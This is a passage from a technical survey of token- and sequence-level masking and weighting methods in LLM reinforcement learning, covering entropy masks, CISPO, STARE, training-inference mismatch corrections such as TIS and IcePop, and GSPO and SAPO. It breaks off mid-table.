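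Clip-Cov nevertheless raised scores in its inventors' tests. The results on verl's page for the method average seven mathematics benchmarks and include clip-higher, the change in DAPO that raises PPO's upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28:

| Base model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Verma tried Clip-Cov after other ways of controlling entropy had failed on an agent that answers questions by searching. With Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

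### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In June 2025, Wang, Yu and colleagues proposed a much larger mask in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They measured entropy at more than a million positions in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. About half were below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens, which they call forking tokens, were often words that redirect or begin an argument, such as "however", "wait" and "suppose". The low-entropy tokens were often word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model choose more predictably, and doing so only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than doing so only at the other tokens.

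Their mask keeps the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy:

$$m_{i,t}=\mathbf 1\big[H_{i,t}\ge\tau_{20\%}\big]$$

Training otherwise follows DAPO, with 16 gradient steps per batch. The loss still divides by the total number of tokens, so masking doesn't give the kept tokens more weight. Scores below are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and lengths are in tokens.

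| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% | Gain on AIME 2025 | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +11.0 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +4.8 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.8 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The effect was weak on the smallest model, which lost 0.6 points on one benchmark. Training the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens cut its accuracy sharply. The exact share of tokens kept mattered little. Keeping 10% instead of 20% slightly lowered the two larger models' scores, and the 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50%. Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, the only model from outside the Qwen family, on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. It still scored higher with the mask than without it, but both scores were so low that Wang and colleagues consider the result less convincing.

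The size of the gradients explains why a trainer can discard four fifths of the tokens with so little harm. The squared length of the gradient on the logits, averaged over the tokens the model might sample, is $1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, this is 0.5, while for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is only 0.02. In the second case, 99% of this average comes from the one sample in a hundred where the model picks the unlikely token. The mask therefore discards many negligible gradients and a few very large ones. Removing the large ones may be why Wang and colleagues saw steadier training at 32B. The later STAPO method masks rare tokens at confident positions directly.

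Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking high-probability tokens hurt GRPO badly. This may be because their mask depends on the sampled token's probability, which shifts the mean score away from zero. Wang and colleagues' mask leaves the mean at zero because entropy depends only on the preceding text. In the example of 0.9 and 0.1, masking the common token leaves a mean of −0.09 on its logit, so every positive advantage moves probability towards the rare token.

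A hard cutoff also treats two nearly identical positions very differently if they fall on either side of it. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) replaces the cutoff with continuous weights, on the argument that a low-entropy distribution can shift only slightly, whatever the reward.

### The case for keeping every gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a 456-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company MiniMax, identifies the same forking words by examining why early GRPO runs failed to produce long reasoning. The researchers traced the failure mainly to clipping. Words that begin a reconsideration, such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck", were rare in the base model, so the first update on a batch often pushed their ratios past the upper bound. With 16 updates per batch, the mask could then exclude them from the other 15. DAPO's higher bound helped less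 than the researchers had hoped.

Their alternative, CISPO, caps the weight and never drops the token:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i,t}\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi(y_{i,t})\right]$$

"sg" means the optimiser treats the weight as a constant and differentiates only the logarithm. The general formula also has a lower bound, which the team switched off. The next table compares the factor that multiplies $A\,s_t$ under standard PPO clipping and under CISPO, with an illustrative cap of 2.

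| Advantage | Update ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

CISPO restores the gradients that PPO removes and limits the case that PPO leaves unbounded. However, it loses the trust region, because a token whose probability has already moved far in the favoured direction still receives gradients that move it further.

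On Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DAPO's mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024, CISPO learned faster than GRPO and DAPO, scoring higher than both after the same number of steps and matching DAPO's score in half as many. Training was still unstable when MiniMax extended the response limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in training at each new length, the ends of responses turned into garbled text. The team attributed this to wrong responses growing longer faster than correct ones, which made negative gradients accumulate at late positions. They stopped repetitive responses early, rebalanced the loss, and lowered both CISPO's cap and the limit on the gradient norm.

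Other experiments support the criticism of the upper bound. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes runs with random rewards, where there is nothing to learn. Clipping at the upper bound still lowered entropy, and clipping at the lower bound raised it. One would expect a mask that depends on the sign of the advantage to cause such drift even when the rewards are pure noise.

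### Steering entropy to a target

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, calculated how a single sampled token changes the entropy at its position. For a token of probability $p$ and a small step $\eta$,

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-A\,\Phi(p),\qquad \Phi(p)=p(\ln p+H)-\sum_v\pi(v)^2(\ln\pi(v)+H)$$

For the two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, the change per unit of step and advantage is:

| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
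|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| Rare | +0.356 | −0.356 |

The rare token has nine times the effect but appears a ninth as often, so the effects cancel if the advantage is unrelated to the token. In practice, entropy falls because of a small imbalance between large opposing terms. Luo and colleagues infer that a slight change in the weights can reverse the imbalance.

The other methods also fit in the table. PPO's upper bound tends to remove rare tokens with positive advantages, which would have raised entropy. Clip-Cov, at the settings above, mostly removes rare tokens with negative advantages, which would have lowered it. Advantage Reweighting shrinks the contribution of both kinds of token.

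STARE selects tokens by their surprisal, $-\ln p$, which is high for improbable tokens. Among tokens with positive advantages, it multiplies the advantages of the 10% with the highest surprisal by 1.1, but only while the batch's average entropy is below a target of 0.3. Above the target, training reverts to GRPO. A second version also multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens with negative advantages by 0.9. Neither version masks tokens or changes the sign of any gradient.

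The first version averaged 54.4% over six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 49.1% for a strengthened GRPO baseline. With Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 60.7%, compared with 56.1% for the baseline. Without the entropy target, a factor of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, factors from 1.05 upwards made entropy grow, and a factor of 2 led to divergence. With the target, any factor from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near 0.3.

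STARE and Advantage Reweighting adjust the weight of rare tokens in successful responses in opposite directions, yet both reported gains. The tasks, models and training lengths differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to argue that rare tokens are inherently harmful or valuable.

### Close calls instead of entropy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that entropy can pick out the wrong positions. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.4 equally. The entropy is 3.4 nats, although each alternative has a probability of only 0.0004. A 70/30 choice between two continuations has an entropy of only 0.61 nats, which would fall below the 0.672 cutoff that Wang and colleagues measured.

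The method, MCPO, uses the gap between the two most likely tokens, $M=p_1-p_2$. A gap of 0.9 or more gives an uncertainty score $h$ of 0, a gap of 0.3 or less gives 1, and values in between scale linearly. Each token's advantage is then

$$A_{i,t}=A_i\,\frac{w_{i,t}}{\bar w_i},\qquad w_{i,t}=4^{\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,h_{i,t}}$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the average weight in the response. In a successful response with three tokens whose gaps are 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the tokens receive 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the original advantage. In a failed response the order reverses, and the confident token takes most of the blame.

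In short runs of 200 steps, MCPO raised the average score from 29.4% to 36.0% for MiniCPM5-2B-Base, over five samples of training problems, and from 23.0% to 27.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, over three. But Liu and colleagues compared it only with plain GRPO. They acknowledge that without a comparison to an entropy-based method or randomly assigned weights, the experiment cannot show that the margin picks better positions. Answers also became two to three times longer. Across all the runs on each base model, those with longer answers tended to have higher scores, but each method had too few runs to show this pattern separately. Length also makes the 80/20 result harder to interpret, although the largest gain in that work came with the smallest proportional increase in length.

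### Faster learning or steadier training?

Researchers often call the loss of entropy "entropy collapse", but accuracy doesn't always fall with it. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps. The baseline's entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 then levelled off. With STARE, accuracy kept rising until the end of training. STARE was valuable here because it prolonged learning, not because it prevented a breakdown.

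Low entropy doesn't always make a model worse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with eight updates per batch, GRPO with one, and Clip-Cov. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they averaged 45.5%, 50.1% and 50.7% respectively. On Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO with one update and Clip-Cov both averaged about 50%, based on their individual benchmark scores (the printed average for Clip-Cov is more than a point too low). Entropy still fell to nearly zero with one update per batch. Using a single update to avoid stale data thus brought almost all of Clip-Cov's gain without preserving entropy, although the single-update runs also used a higher learning rate. The paper's own method, which rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy, added about two points.

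Entropy throughout training may matter more than its final level. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that runs with lower entropy throughout training performed worse, while a difference in entropy only in the last steps had little effect.

The clearest evidence on stability is against Clip-Cov. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, and never recovered. Responses had grown to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. A run with another method, GTPO, lost nearly all its entropy early but still finished at 71.0%. During the Clip-Cov failure, most updates had no difference in rewards to learn from and no tokens that met the mask's criterion. Once nearly every response fails, all the advantages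 in a group are zero, so reweighting or masking them cannot restore the model's performance.

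## August to October 2025: masking tokens on which two engines disagree

Masks based on entropy and probability rely on the training software computing the same token probabilities that the model used to sample the rollout. In a blog post of 5 August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that it often doesn't.

Most training systems load the model into two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text as fast as possible, then a training engine such as FSDP recomputes the probability of every generated token and calculates the gradients. Given the same weights, the two engines should assign the same probabilities, but Yao and colleagues found clear differences with Qwen2.5-32B. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 where FSDP gave 0.

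The MiniMax researchers had run into the same problem a few months earlier. In *MiniMax-M1* they traced it to very large activations in the model's output layer, and running that layer in 32-bit precision brought the two sets of probabilities closer. Yao and colleagues tried this fix and also made vLLM return the exact probabilities it had sampled from, which it did not do by default. Both changes helped, but a gap between the two sets of probabilities remained.

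### Why a small gap matters

Let $q$ be the inference engine's distribution at some position and $p$ the training engine's. The usual update samples from $q$ but differentiates $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[A\,\nabla\log p(v)\big]$$

When every candidate token has the same advantage $A$, the expected update should again be zero. Instead, the logit of token $v$ changes on average by $A\,(q(v)-p(v))$ per unit of step size. If the inference engine gives a token probability $q(v)=0.12$ and the training engine gives it $p(v)=0.10$, an advantage of $+1$ raises its logit by 0.02 on average and an advantage of $-1$ lowers it by 0.02, only because the engines disagree. Both engines load the updated weights, so the change affects both $q$ and $p$ and may not narrow the gap between them.

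PPO's clipping cannot detect disagreement between the two engines. The update ratio compares the training engine with itself, so it starts at 1 however much the engines disagree, as Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) point out in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*.

Ke and colleagues also found unusually direct evidence that disagreement between the engines can cause a collapse. Software can run a model's operations one by one ("eager" mode) or compile several into a single GPU routine. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all four combinations of modes for the training and inference engines. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode, but when the modes differed, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. With the training engine in eager mode, switching the inference engine from compiled to eager made training stable without making the arithmetic more precise.

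The average gap per token can be tiny. Ke and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.00065 nats per token between the engines at identical weights, using the same model under default settings, which also led to collapse. Over 10,000 tokens this adds up to 6.5 nats, so the inference engine assigns a typical response roughly 700 times the probability that the training engine does.

### Where the disagreement comes from

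Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format these models usually run in, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Engines usually add long sums at higher precision, which reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

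The order of addition varies with the batch size, how GPUs divide a matrix among themselves and how a GPU routine, or kernel, splits up its work. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) gives the example of two common attention kernels that sum the softmax denominator in different orders. The engines also run the model differently. According to the slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch*, the training engine reads a finished response in a single pass and divides the model by layers, while the inference engine produces one token at a time using a cache and divides individual matrices.

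Rounding adds a further difference. Suppose a model applies operation $f$ and then operation $g$, and let $R$ denote rounding to BF16. An engine that runs the operations separately may compute $R(g(R(f(x))))$, while one that fuses them computes $R(g(f(x)))$. The two results can differ. Some inference engines also store each cached value in eight bits to save memory, which increases the difference.

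In a mixture-of-experts model, these small errors can have large effects. At each layer, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the last expert to qualify scores 0.1250 and the next one 0.1249, a rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on logits in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In a dense model, which sends every token through all its weights, the differences between engines stayed close to zero. In the mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the engines chose different experts at more layers. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) also identifies routing as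 the main source of the mismatch in such models. A trainer can address this by replaying the inference engine's choice of experts.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in their slides *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* that the largest gap between the two engines in a response grows with the response's length and with the difference in how the engines divide the model across GPUs. Length has this effect partly because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group compared positions within responses and found a wider spread of gaps at later positions even before training began. As training went on, the gaps grew at earlier positions too. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured a gap over whole responses that was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, which is also a 16-bit format but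 keeps fewer digits.

### Capping the ratio: TIS

Yao and colleagues treated the gap as a sampling problem and corrected it with truncated importance sampling (TIS). For each token, the trainer computes the mismatch ratio at the weights that generated the rollout,

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

and multiplies the token's usual PPO or GRPO term by a capped version of it:

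$$\min(k_t,C)\cdot\min\big(r_tA,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

As in CISPO, the weight is treated as a constant. It can fall towards 0 but cannot exceed $C$, which is 2 in Lambert's sample code. The update ratio $r_t$ is still clipped separately.

In their slides, Yao and colleagues compare TIS with simpler alternatives on grade-school mathematics, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Only TIS worked consistently. Without a cap, large ratios amplified the noise in the gradient. Another variant divided the current training probability directly by the inference probability and applied PPO's clipping to the result. This ratio mixes numerical error with changes from learning, so a token with $k_t=1.5$ and a positive advantage falls outside the clipping interval before the policy has moved. With no correction, entropy could collapse.

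TIS improved training in the original experiment, which used Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO recipe. The benefit depended on how much the two engines differed and how difficult the task was. In a DAPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the engines differed less, TIS did not always help, though it did no harm. On grade-school problems, the mismatch may have made little difference even to the 32-billion-parameter model.

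### Eight-bit rollouts

Correcting for the mismatch between engines also lets trainers accept more of it in exchange for speed. In the 32-billion-parameter DAPO setting, generating rollouts took about 70% of training time, so halving generation time would shorten training by about 35%. Quantisation can speed up generation by storing the inference engine's numbers in eight bits while the training engine stays in BF16.

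Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in FlashRL, an add-on for vLLM. Without TIS, models trained on eight-bit rollouts scored well below those trained on BF16 rollouts. With TIS, they matched models trained on BF16 rollouts with TIS and outscored those trained on BF16 rollouts without it. The experiment is useful for more than the gain in speed, because it deliberately increased the mismatch. Performance fell when the mismatch grew and recovered when the trainer reweighted the tokens, as one would expect if the mismatch caused the drop.

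*Jet-RL* (2026) reports that BF16 training with eight-bit rollouts works when the model already performs well on the task, but that on harder reasoning tasks, or with weaker base models, the training curve soon diverges from the one obtained with BF16 rollouts. Errors that are negligible in short responses accumulate over long ones.

### Masking both tails: IcePop

Zhao and colleagues published IcePop on 19 September 2025. They accepted that TIS prevents a quick crash, but argued that a capped token still adds a small disturbance to the update. In their account these disturbances build up, and benchmark scores eventually level off. IcePop therefore masks any token on which the engines disagree too much:

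1. The inference engine samples the response and records each token's probability.
2. The training engine recomputes those probabilities with the same weights.
3. The trainer divides the second probability by the first to get $k_t$.
4. If $k_t$ lies between 0.5 and 5, the trainer multiplies the token's GRPO term by $k_t$. Otherwise it multiplies the term by 0.

The table shows the weight that three tokens receive, with a cap of 2 for TIS.

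| Inference probability | Training probability | Ratio | No correction | TIS | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

At a ratio of 8, TIS doubles the weight of a token that IcePop masks. At a ratio of 0.1, the two methods give nearly the same weight. By the earlier formula for two tokens, the gradient of the token at 0.1, whose training probability is 0.05, has a length of about 1.34, which TIS reduces to 0.13. Under TIS, the token at a ratio of 8 has a gradient of about 2.6, roughly 20 times as large. Yao and colleagues found extreme tokens with an inference probability of 1 and a training probability of 0. Both methods give these tokens a weight of practically zero. Uncorrected training gives them full weight, and their gradients are about as large as a token's gradient can be.

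In the middle row, IcePop gives the token more weight than TIS does. The methods therefore differ below 0.5, between 2 and 5, and above 5. A comparison of complete training runs cannot show which of these differences matters.

### The comparison runs

*Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report by Ant Group's Ling Team, gives the most detailed results for IcePop. The team trained Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, 0.75 billion of them active per token. Under plain GRPO, reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps and the gradient norm exploded. With TIS or IcePop, training was stable for all 600 steps. IcePop raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems by more than 14 points, from 63%, and its final score was about 6% higher than TIS's in relative terms.

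The evidence that TIS plateaus comes largely from this comparison, which shows one curve per method on one small model. The largest gap in log-probability between the engines also grew faster under TIS, and the Ling Team suggests that the tokens TIS keeps are responsible. However, the plotted gap is the inference value minus the training value, so its largest values belong to tokens with ratios near 0, whose contribution TIS already reduces to almost nothing. If capped tokens cause the growth, they must do so indirectly, through the model weights that all tokens share.

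That plot includes masked tokens, because its maxima are log-probability gaps above 10 and a gap above 0.7 puts a token below IcePop's lower bound. The smaller gap under IcePop therefore doesn't come from leaving the worst tokens out of the average.

The Ling Team explains the growth with a theorem. Let $\delta_t$ be the KL divergence between the engines at step $t$ and $\mu$ the step size. Once the divergence passes a certain level,

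$$\delta_{t+1}\ge\Big(1+\frac{\eta}{2}\mu\Big)\delta_t$$

for some positive constant $\eta$. If the factor were 1.01, the gap would double in about 70 steps. But the proof assumes that the error in the gradient always pushes the engines further apart, by an amount at least proportional to the existing gap. This is most of what needs explaining. The theorem describes how a collapse could feed on itself, and the evidence that it does so comes from the training curves.

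IcePop masked only one or two tokens per thousand for most of the run. The share rose sharply as training continued, which the Ling Team takes as a sign that harmful updates were becoming more common.

Although these numbers are small, the choice of band affected stability. Training stayed stable when the band was widened to 0.4–5, but narrowing it to 0.5–2 destabilised training at once, with an erratic gradient norm and a sharp rise in mismatch. Tokens with ratios between 2 and 5 therefore seem to carry a learning signal, and removing it biases the update. If these tokens were mostly noise, masking them should have helped.

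Caps can fail in the same way. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on a small mixture-of-experts model, its average score fell from 31.4% to 8.9%, below the 28.9% it had scored before training. The lower cap affected only 4.3% of tokens.

### Should a suspect token keep some weight?

The argument for capping rather than masking is that a token with a ratio $k_t$ of 8 deserves extra weight. A cap gives it less weight than it should have but preserves the direction of its gradient, while a mask removes the signal along with the noise. The masked tokens may also be where the signal is most valuable. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, $k_t$ cannot exceed 1 divided by the inference probability, so the upper bound of 5 can remove a token only if the inference engine gave it a probability below 0.2. The Ling Team found that masked tokens had higher entropy than other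 tokens, which makes them more likely to be the forking tokens on which Wang and colleagues trained exclusively.

Supporters of masking doubt that large ratios in mixture-of-experts models are worth using. Hu (2025) argues that capping suits the small precision errors between vLLM and FSDP but is often not enough when the engines send a token to different experts. The weight can then become extreme and the sample statistically unreliable, so dropping it is safer. Importance sampling is mathematically valid whatever the reason for the disagreement, if the engines record their probabilities correctly. The objection is really to variance, because these tokens still count double when their weights are capped.

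In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the ratio. This supports limiting high ratios with a cap or a mask, but leaves little variance for IcePop's lower bound to remove. A token with a ratio below 0.5 already has less than half its full weight, so masking it removes little noise and little signal. The Ling Team compared lower bounds of only 0.5 and 0.4, which are too close to show whether training needs one.

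Yu, Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison outside Ant Group. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three runs per method, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | No correction | Uncapped ratio | TIS | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 34.2 ± 0.6 |
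| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 36.7 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |

IcePop did better than TIS on the two weaker models and about equally well on the strongest. Its clearest lead was on the first model, but the TIS runs also varied most there, so three runs are too few to be sure how large the lead is. Even the uncorrected runs ended slightly above the base models' averages. The table therefore compares how well the models learned, and cannot show which method would keep training stable under a mismatch severe enough to cause collapse.

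### Ring-1T

The Ling Team then used IcePop at a much larger scale to train Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token. The team describes it as the first open-source reasoning model of that size. The main reinforcement-learning stage used IcePop's standard band of 0.5 to 5, and each step used 480 prompts, with eight responses of up to 65,536 tokens per prompt. A later stage for general tasks such as writing used shorter responses and ordinary GRPO.

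With GRPO alone, the gradient norm and the mismatch rose rapidly in the reasoning stage. IcePop kept both much steadier over roughly 400 steps. The average absolute gap in log-probability stayed between about 0.026 and 0.029 nats in both runs, while the largest gap ranged from about 10 to 26 nats. At this scale too, the average was a poor guide to the few tokens on which the engines disagreed most.

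These curves show that the mask kept a very large run steady for the length of the comparison. They don't measure how much it contributed to the finished model's scores, which also depend on the data, the supervised training and the later stage. The team also didn't report a TIS run at this size.

IcePop doesn't change either engine, so the numerical differences between them remain, and the Ling Team calls these "a latent source of instability". The mask can still interrupt the process by which bad updates enlarge the mismatch, but only if the band continues to catch the harmful tokens. In May 2026 the method's developers, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), reported runs in which the mismatch kept growing while IcePop masked fewer and fewer tokens.

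## September 2025 to mid-2026: masking whole responses

IcePop masks the tokens on which the inference and training engines disagree and trains on the rest of the response. Some researchers object that the disagreement affects the rest too. Suppose the inference engine samples an early token with probability 0.5, the training engine gives that token 0.01, and the engines agree on the next 5,000 tokens. IcePop masks the early token, whose probability ratio is 0.02, and gives the other 5,000 full weight. But the policy in the training engine would reach those 5,000 tokens only a fiftieth as often as the inference engine would, so exact importance sampling would give each of them a weight of 0.02.

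A token's own ratio doesn't account for how likely the prefix was. On this view, weighting and masking should apply to the whole response, as the reward does.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, made this case in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (July 2025). They had seen GRPO training collapse and could not recover it, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping bounds. They blame the token-level weights. Importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, they argue, but GRPO samples only one token for each prefix, so its weights add noise without correcting the distribution. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the average runs over all rollouts in training, and a weight for a whole response also rests on a single sample.

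Their method, GSPO, replaces the token's update ratio in the clipped objective with

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}=\exp\Big(\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\log r_t\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Every token in a response gets the same weight, and clipping removes the whole response. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and each response length would need its own clipping bounds.

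With the root, $s$ is also no longer an importance weight. A 10,000-token response at GSPO's lower bound of 0.9997 has become 20 times less likely under the current policy, but its weight is still 0.9997. Since $s$ stays so close to 1, GSPO in practice applies a sequence mask to gradients that are almost unweighted.

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per batch. After a single update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed, which makes token ratios jump. GRPO needed to replay the earlier expert choices to train properly. GSPO trained steadily without doing so, probably because averaging over thousands of tokens cancels many of the jumps. It also learned faster than GRPO while clipping about 100 times the share of tokens.

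### A smooth weight instead of a cut

In November 2025 members of the same team criticised GSPO's hard cut. If a few tokens push the ratio of a response over the bound, GSPO also discards the thousands of tokens that have barely changed. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, go back to token ratios and replace clipping with a smooth function. Their method, SAPO, multiplies each token's unclipped term by

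$$w(r)=\mathrm{sech}^2\Big(\frac{\tau}{2}(r-1)\Big)$$

which is 1 when the ratio is 1 and falls towards 0 as the ratio grows. The temperature $\tau$ is 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. The table shows the total factor on $A\,s_t$, where $s_t$ is again the token's score.

| Update ratio | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | SAPO, positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
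| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | Below 0.000001 |

SAPO thus keeps most of the gradients that PPO clips at moderate ratios, and almost eliminates the extreme ones that PPO leaves unbounded.

Gao and colleagues also show that when the ratios within a response are close to 1 and similar to one another, SAPO behaves like GSPO with a smooth gate, $\mathrm{sech}^2(\tfrac{\tau}{2}\log s)$. These conditions usually held in the more than 100,000 responses they checked. The methods are similar only in form, because at $s=1.0004$, where GSPO discards a response with a positive advantage, SAPO's gate is still 0.99999996. SAPO acts on individual outliers but does almost nothing about a small drift spread over a whole response.

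In their main comparison, on a model fine-tuned from the same 30-billion-parameter base, SAPO stayed stable and scored highest, while GSPO and GRPO with expert replay both collapsed early. Gao and colleagues say they used the hyperparameters from the GSPO paper, in which GSPO had trained steadily throughout, so its stability must depend on something else, such as the data or the starting checkpoint. They also say that every method may eventually become unstable, but that SAPO stays stable for longer.

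Training stability depended heavily on the temperature for negative advantages, and was highest at 1.05 and lowest at 0.95. Gao and colleagues explain this by saying that lowering one token's probability raises the logits of all the others, most of which are irrelevant. However, each of those logits rises in proportion to the token's existing probability, so an irrelevant token gains very little. The sensitivity is also surprising because moving $\tau$ from 1 to 1.05 changes the factor by only about 2% at a ratio of 2. Either a few extreme tokens determine whether a run stays stable, or part of the difference is chance.

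*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) later combined smooth weighting with a sequence-level objective, on the grounds that methods like SAPO still assign credit token by token.

### Product or mean

GSPO's ratio compares the training engine only with itself. "When Speed Kills Stability", a post of 17 September 2025 by Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, introduced masking whole responses for disagreement between engines. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, using 1,024 rollouts per step. Four GRPO runs learned well for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed. Stale data could not explain the failure, because some of these runs made only one update per batch. The usual fixes did not help either, so they suspected the gap between the engines.

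Let $\rho_t$ be a token's update ratio times its mismatch ratio, so that it covers both staleness and mismatch. For a response of $T$ tokens, let $\rho(y)$ be the product of all its $\rho_t$. One can then control the response in three ways:

| Version | Factor on the whole response |
|---|---|
| Truncated | $\min(\rho(y),C)$ |
| Masked | $\rho(y)$ if it is at most $C$, otherwise 0 |
| Geometric mean | 1 if $\rho(y)^{1/T}$ lies in a band around 1, otherwise 0 |

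In a follow-up, Li and Liu (2025) argue for truncation. They show that the bias of token-level weights can grow with the square of the response length, while the full product of token ratios is unbiased, but its variance can grow exponentially. If each token's ratio has a variance of 0.001, the product over 10,000 tokens has a variance of about 22,000. Truncation caps the product, which limits this variance but also gives the largest weight to the responses on which the policies differ most. With a cap of 2, a response whose product is 900 counts twice as much as one on which the policies agree perfectly, whereas a mask would drop it.

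Both versions treat long responses badly, because the product tends to shrink with length. At the gap between engines that Ke and colleagues measured, it is only about 1/700 for a typical response of 10,000 tokens. The geometric mean avoids this but creates a blind spot, as five constructed responses show:

| Response | Product | Geometric mean | Mean absolute log-ratio | Largest absolute log-ratio |
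|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each with log-ratio −0.001 | 0.905 | 0.9990 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 tokens, each with log-ratio −0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.9990 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 tokens, one with ratio 0.0001, the rest 1 | 0.0001 | 0.912 | 0.092 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 tokens, one with ratio 0.0001, the rest 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 tokens, alternating between 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

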